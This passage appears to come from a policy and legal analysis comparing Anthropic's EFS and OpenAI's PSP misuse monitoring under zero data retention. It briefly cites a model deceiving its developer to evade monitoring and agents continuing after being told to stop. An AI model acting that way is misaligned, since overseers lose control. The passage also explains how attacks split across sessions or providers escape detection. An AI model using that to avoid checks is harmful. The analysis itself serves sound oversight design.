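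SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. If an agent at a retailer tried to hide its actions from EFS, the retailer would receive any alert and hold the conversation records. SB 53 would require Anthropic, not the retailer, to report the incident, but Anthropic might not know it had happened. This rule fits EFS worst of all the reporting rules, but Anthropic could fix the problem by having customers forward such cases.

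Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks, so a victim of a missed attack couldn't rely on it as if it were a law. Version 3.4 has been in effect since July. Anthropic also has a policy for reporting noncompliance with the framework and protecting people who report it, which gives employees a way to object if they think EFS leaves a serious risk unmonitored. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California, which SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

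US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The newer AI laws likewise mostly create duties to report rather than duties to monitor.

### What the law leaves open

It is unclear whether Anthropic "knows" about an incident when its systems have written an alert that no employee has read. A court could decide that a company knows only what its people know, or that it can't avoid knowledge by arranging for nobody to look. The second view would make EFS riskier for Anthropic, since an unread alert could have triggered a deadline.

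On Bedrock, Amazon's systems write the alert. Anthropic is still the model's developer under the AI Act, but it would be harder to argue that Anthropic knew about something recorded only in Amazon's environment and the customer's.

The law also sets few rules for what customers owe Anthropic. The AI Act will require companies that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as some hiring tools, to tell the provider about serious incidents. That duty doesn't apply yet, and it wouldn't cover most ordinary uses of Claude. Banks in the US must notify their regulator within 36 hours of certain serious computer incidents, but that rule covers disruption to banking, not harm that a bank's employee causes elsewhere.

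A victim might sue a customer that ignored its alerts. The unread Safety Case would be strong evidence that the company could have known about the attack. The victim would still have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and that a prompt response would have prevented the damage. The second point could depend on how long before the break-in the alert arrived. The company would have a hard time arguing that three weeks was too little time to respond, but an alert that arrived an hour before might have made no difference.

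### Companies that build on Claude

The person who misuses Claude often doesn't work for the company that pays Anthropic. Suppose a software company sells a document-search product built on Claude to 200 law firms, and a lawyer at one firm uses it to plan a break-in. The software company is Anthropic's customer and is responsible for the account. The law firm may have no relationship with Anthropic.

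The software company is poorly placed to judge the alert. It doesn't know what work the lawyer was supposed to do, and its staff may not be allowed to read the firm's privileged documents. If they read them anyway, the law firm has the same problem it had with Anthropic's reviewers. The software company may also hesitate to accuse a paying client.

The endorsements of EFS suggest different arrangements. Snowflake says that "data stays in the customer's environment, under keys they control", so its clients would presumably keep the conversations and could investigate misuse themselves. Cognition promises that customer data stays on "our side", which suggests that Cognition would keep the conversations. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic's chief executive described EFS as a way to keep the data of Salesforce's customers private. It is unclear from these statements who would receive a Safety Case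 about a client's employee.

The case is simpler when a reseller only handles the purchase. US government agencies can buy Claude through Carahsoft, but Anthropic's terms for these sales apply directly to the agency. An alert about an agency's employee should therefore go to the agency, and Carahsoft doesn't need to see it.

A software company that builds a product on Claude first needs a way to tell its clients apart. With each request to Anthropic's API, it can include an anonymous user ID that it can match to a client and an employee. Anthropic also offers user profiles, which hold information about the software company's end customers but no prompts or outputs. Zero retention doesn't cover these profiles, so Anthropic keeps them until the software company deletes them. A law firm might object to that if it considers even its use of the product confidential.

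The contract between the software company and each client should specify who receives an alert, how soon the other party must be told, and who may read the conversations. It should also name someone at the client who can receive alerts about the client's IT staff. Otherwise, the software company could forward an alert to the person it concerns.

Anthropic may suspend a customer if any of its users breaks the rules, so one lawyer's break-in could cut off all 200 of the software company's client firms. The company would also have to pay if a victim sued Anthropic over the lawyer's actions. It therefore has good reason to require clients to cover the cost of their own employees' misuse. It also has good reason to give each client a separate workspace and API key where possible, so it can disable one without affecting the rest.

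Sending every alert directly to the law firms would protect privacy best, but a thief with logins from 20 of them might go unnoticed because each firm would see only one minor alert. The software company could receive a copy of each Safety Case while the firms kept the conversations.

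## How does OpenAI's answer to the same problem differ?

OpenAI also has business customers with zero data retention and wants to detect misuse that no single request reveals. Like EFS, its Private Safety Processing (PSP) system puts conversations in the customer's storage and keeps the provider's staff from reading them. But PSP appears to store far fewer conversations, and it alerts OpenAI when something looks wrong.

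OpenAI's 19 August announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), gives much the same reasons as Anthropic for monitoring across requests, including repeated probing of safeguards and agents that keep working after their user tells them to stop.

### What PSP stores, and where

Press accounts disagree about whether PSP stores anything. Under zero retention, OpenAI keeps no copy of the content, but its announcement says that the content "remains on infrastructure the customer controls", where automated systems use it. OpenAI's documentation tells customers that they must set up this storage themselves. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, a Ukrainian news article (Сизов, 2026), is therefore only partly right when it describes a system that looks for misuse without storing any customer data.

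*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, explains the process using OpenAI's implementation guide. When a safety classifier flags an interaction as suspicious, or a sampling policy selects an interaction, PSP encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location. If the customer uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

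When the automated systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August and planned to start rolling it out in September. Convective reports that the rollout began on 22 September, in phases, for API customers. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed PSP as a form of zero retention and referred to a technical white paper. The August announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it can't be used to compare how much misuse PSP and EFS catch.

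OpenAI's zero retention has some of the same gaps as Anthropic's. It doesn't cover batch processing or uploaded files, so a developer who uses them may leave data with OpenAI even when zero retention is on. OpenAI does prevent one common mistake. If a developer's software asks OpenAI to store a response from one of its two main text services, OpenAI ignores the request.

### When OpenAI can withdraw zero retention

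OpenAI doesn't promise zero retention unconditionally. It reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing. It has two arrangements for this:

- **Private Retention with PSP**, formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps conversations in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff can't review them unless the law requires it.
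- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and lets its staff read them. OpenAI can impose it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

It is unclear who holds the encryption keys under Private Retention. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that the customer would control and OpenAI staff would have no copy of. The November documentation says only that the logs are encrypted. It also allows for human review where the law requires it, which would be difficult if only the customer could decrypt the text for a person to read. The exception may apply only to flagged images, or OpenAI may have changed the design. A company moved to this arrangement should ask OpenAI which explanation is correct.

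Anthropic's rule depends on the model, so a law firm can see from the list of Covered Models that it needs EFS or 30-day retention for Fable. Under OpenAI's exceptions, which depend on the customer, the same firm could start with zero retention and later receive a notice that OpenAI will keep its conversations. OpenAI wrote in August that customers need "predictability", but these exceptions limit how much of it they get.

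OpenAI and Anthropic treat customers who never had zero retention in similar ways. By default, OpenAI keeps their API conversations in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and longer when required by law or needed to prevent harm.

### EFS and PSP compared

The right-hand column describes PSP for customers with zero retention.

| | EFS ZDR | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta since 23 November | Phased rollout since 22 September |
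| What is stored | Prompts and responses generally | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects |
| Where | The customer's storage with Amazon or Google; Microsoft planned | The customer's storage with Amazon or Microsoft |
| For how long | Reportedly 30 days | 30 days |
| Customer's own key | Optional | Apparently optional |
| Who runs the automated review | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on the services they manage | OpenAI |
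| Who receives the alert | The customer; unclear whether Anthropic's staff can see it | The customer in full; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
| Can the provider's staff read content? | No, though Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions may apply | No, except images flagged as possible child abuse material and anything the customer shares |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides about enforcement |

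Which clouds each product supports could matter more to some companies than anything else in the table. A company that keeps everything with Microsoft can use PSP today but has to wait for EFS. One that uses only Google has the opposite problem.

### Storing some conversations or all of them

PSP leaves the customer with much less data to protect, so an intruder who got into the storage would find far fewer confidential documents. If a company sends 10 million requests a month, and PSP stores the 1% that its classifiers refer and 1% of the rest, it stores about 200,000 interactions. EFS would store all 10 million.

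The disadvantage is that an attack in harmless-looking pieces may leave almost nothing to compare. Suppose an attacker spreads a break-in over 40 separate sessions with one request each, and none of the requests looks suspicious enough for a classifier to refer. PSP then stores only the ones that it happens to sample:

| Share of requests sampled | Average number stored, out of 40 | Chance that at most one is stored |
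|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 94% |
| 5% | 2 | 40% |
| 10% | 4 | 8% |
| All | 40 | 0% |

These sampling rates are assumptions. OpenAI could improve on random sampling by having its classifiers refer anything faintly suspicious, or by sampling an account more heavily after the first warning. Longer conversations also help, because one stored interaction can contain many earlier steps.

PSP should do much better against someone who submits the same forbidden question worded 500 different ways. Even if the classifiers refer only a fifth of the attempts, the storage will contain about 100 nearly identical prompts.

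An investigator also has less evidence. If the insurer with the stolen API key used PSP, most of the thief's conversations might be missing from its storage. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who describes PSP as a way to detect abuse, not a forensic record for the customer, and notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A company that uses PSP should therefore keep its own logs, though this gives up some of the privacy it gained by storing less.

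### What the provider learns from an alert

In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position, and perhaps past it, because the customer now holds the case and Anthropic may not see the alert.

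OpenAI's approach works better when the customer is the one misusing the model. If the consulting firm that hacks its clients' competitors used PSP, OpenAI would learn that a serious cybersecurity alert had occurred and could suspend the firm. With EFS, the firm might be the only one to know about the alert. A provider that receives a signal for each alert can also more easily notice a company that never reads its alerts.

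False alerts harm honest customers. OpenAI can use an alert to decide whether to act against an account, but it can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is correct. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant text, but a law firm might then have to choose between showing OpenAI a privileged document and losing access to the model. In a good appeals process, the firm could describe the work first, and OpenAI would ask for the text only as a last resort.

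### Did competition force Anthropic's change?

新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, suggests that OpenAI's announcement forced Anthropic to reveal its alternative early. The dates make this tempting:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Discloses a "major project" to change retention | |
| 9 June | The 30-day rule takes effect | |
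| 19 August | | Previews PSP |
| 20 August | Bloomberg and Reuters report its plan for storage in the customer's cloud | |
| 1 September | Announces EFS and a temporary exemption from retention | |
| 22 September | | Starts the PSP rollout |
| 23 November | Opens the EFS beta | |

Anthropic presents EFS as the result of long work with customers, and 新智元 accepts that the consultation came first. If Reuters' source is right that the consultation had gone on for months, OpenAI's preview can't have prompted the project.

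The preview could still have affected when Anthropic spoke about its new approach. According to 新智元, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said publicly soon after the 20 August reports that customers would own and control their data, that Anthropic would keep none of it, and that the new approach would arrive in the fall. A company with an unfinished product has reason to say this right after either a competitor's announcement or a leak.

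The temporary exemption is better evidence of competitive pressure than EFS itself. Thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, and months before EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without the conversation storage it had required since June. But Anthropic also launched Fable 5.1 that day, and customers had been complaining since June. Only internal records could show whether Anthropic had decided on the exemption before 19 August.

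Competition may also have started earlier than the public dates show. Both companies were discussing their designs with large customers, some of which probably buy from both, so Anthropic could have heard about PSP before the announcement. Customer complaints and competition are not really separate explanations, because a bank's complaint carries more weight if the bank can move its work to another provider.

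Anthropic clearly influenced OpenAI too. In its announcement, OpenAI criticizes "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. It doesn't name Anthropic, but the description fits the 30-day rule, which gave OpenAI a selling point for its own approach.

### Is customer-held monitoring becoming the norm?

Two of the leading developers now offer misuse monitoring on data the customer keeps, and Amazon and Google run it for Claude on their own services. It isn't yet an industry norm, but large customers could make it one. A bank that has persuaded one supplier to leave conversations in the bank's own storage will probably ask the next supplier for the same. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that designs like OpenAI's could make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, depending on the details and on regulators'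 guidance.

There is no common standard so far. A bank that uses both Claude and OpenAI's models has to set up two systems with different rules about what they store, and its security team has to handle two kinds of alert.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, invites others to help set shared standards. The talk explores remote attestation, in which a server's hardware produces signed proof of the software it is running. Customers could check this proof before letting the monitoring system use their keys. They would then have evidence of what the system does with a conversation, which neither a contract nor a storage log can provide. Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties. Each update changes what the proof should contain, so someone has to inspect the new version before customers can trust it.

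Common standards would also help because attackers can choose which provider to use. Suppose one provider detects 80% of misuse campaigns and another detects 20%. If attackers split evenly between them, half the campaigns are detected, but if they all move to the provider with weaker monitoring, only 20% are. The stricter provider has then protected its own service but has hardly helped the victims.

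Many attackers can't easily switch providers. Someone with a stolen key can use only the provider that issued it, and the provider with weaker monitoring may have a less capable model or better real-time classifiers. But an attacker with access to both could do the suspicious-looking steps where monitoring is weak and the rest elsewhere, leaving each provider with only part of the evidence. No provider monitors models that anyone can download and run, so even perfect monitoring by every company would reduce misuse only to the extent that the companies' models are better than the downloadable ones.

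A careless customer also gains from weak monitoring, because it has no storage to secure, no alerts to investigate, and no record that a court could demand. Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, but a customer that keeps no logs has little chance of detecting violations. If providers compete for such customers, each has a reason to require less monitoring. Bank supervisors and other regulators could remove much of that incentive by setting the same minimum monitoring requirements whichever model a company uses.
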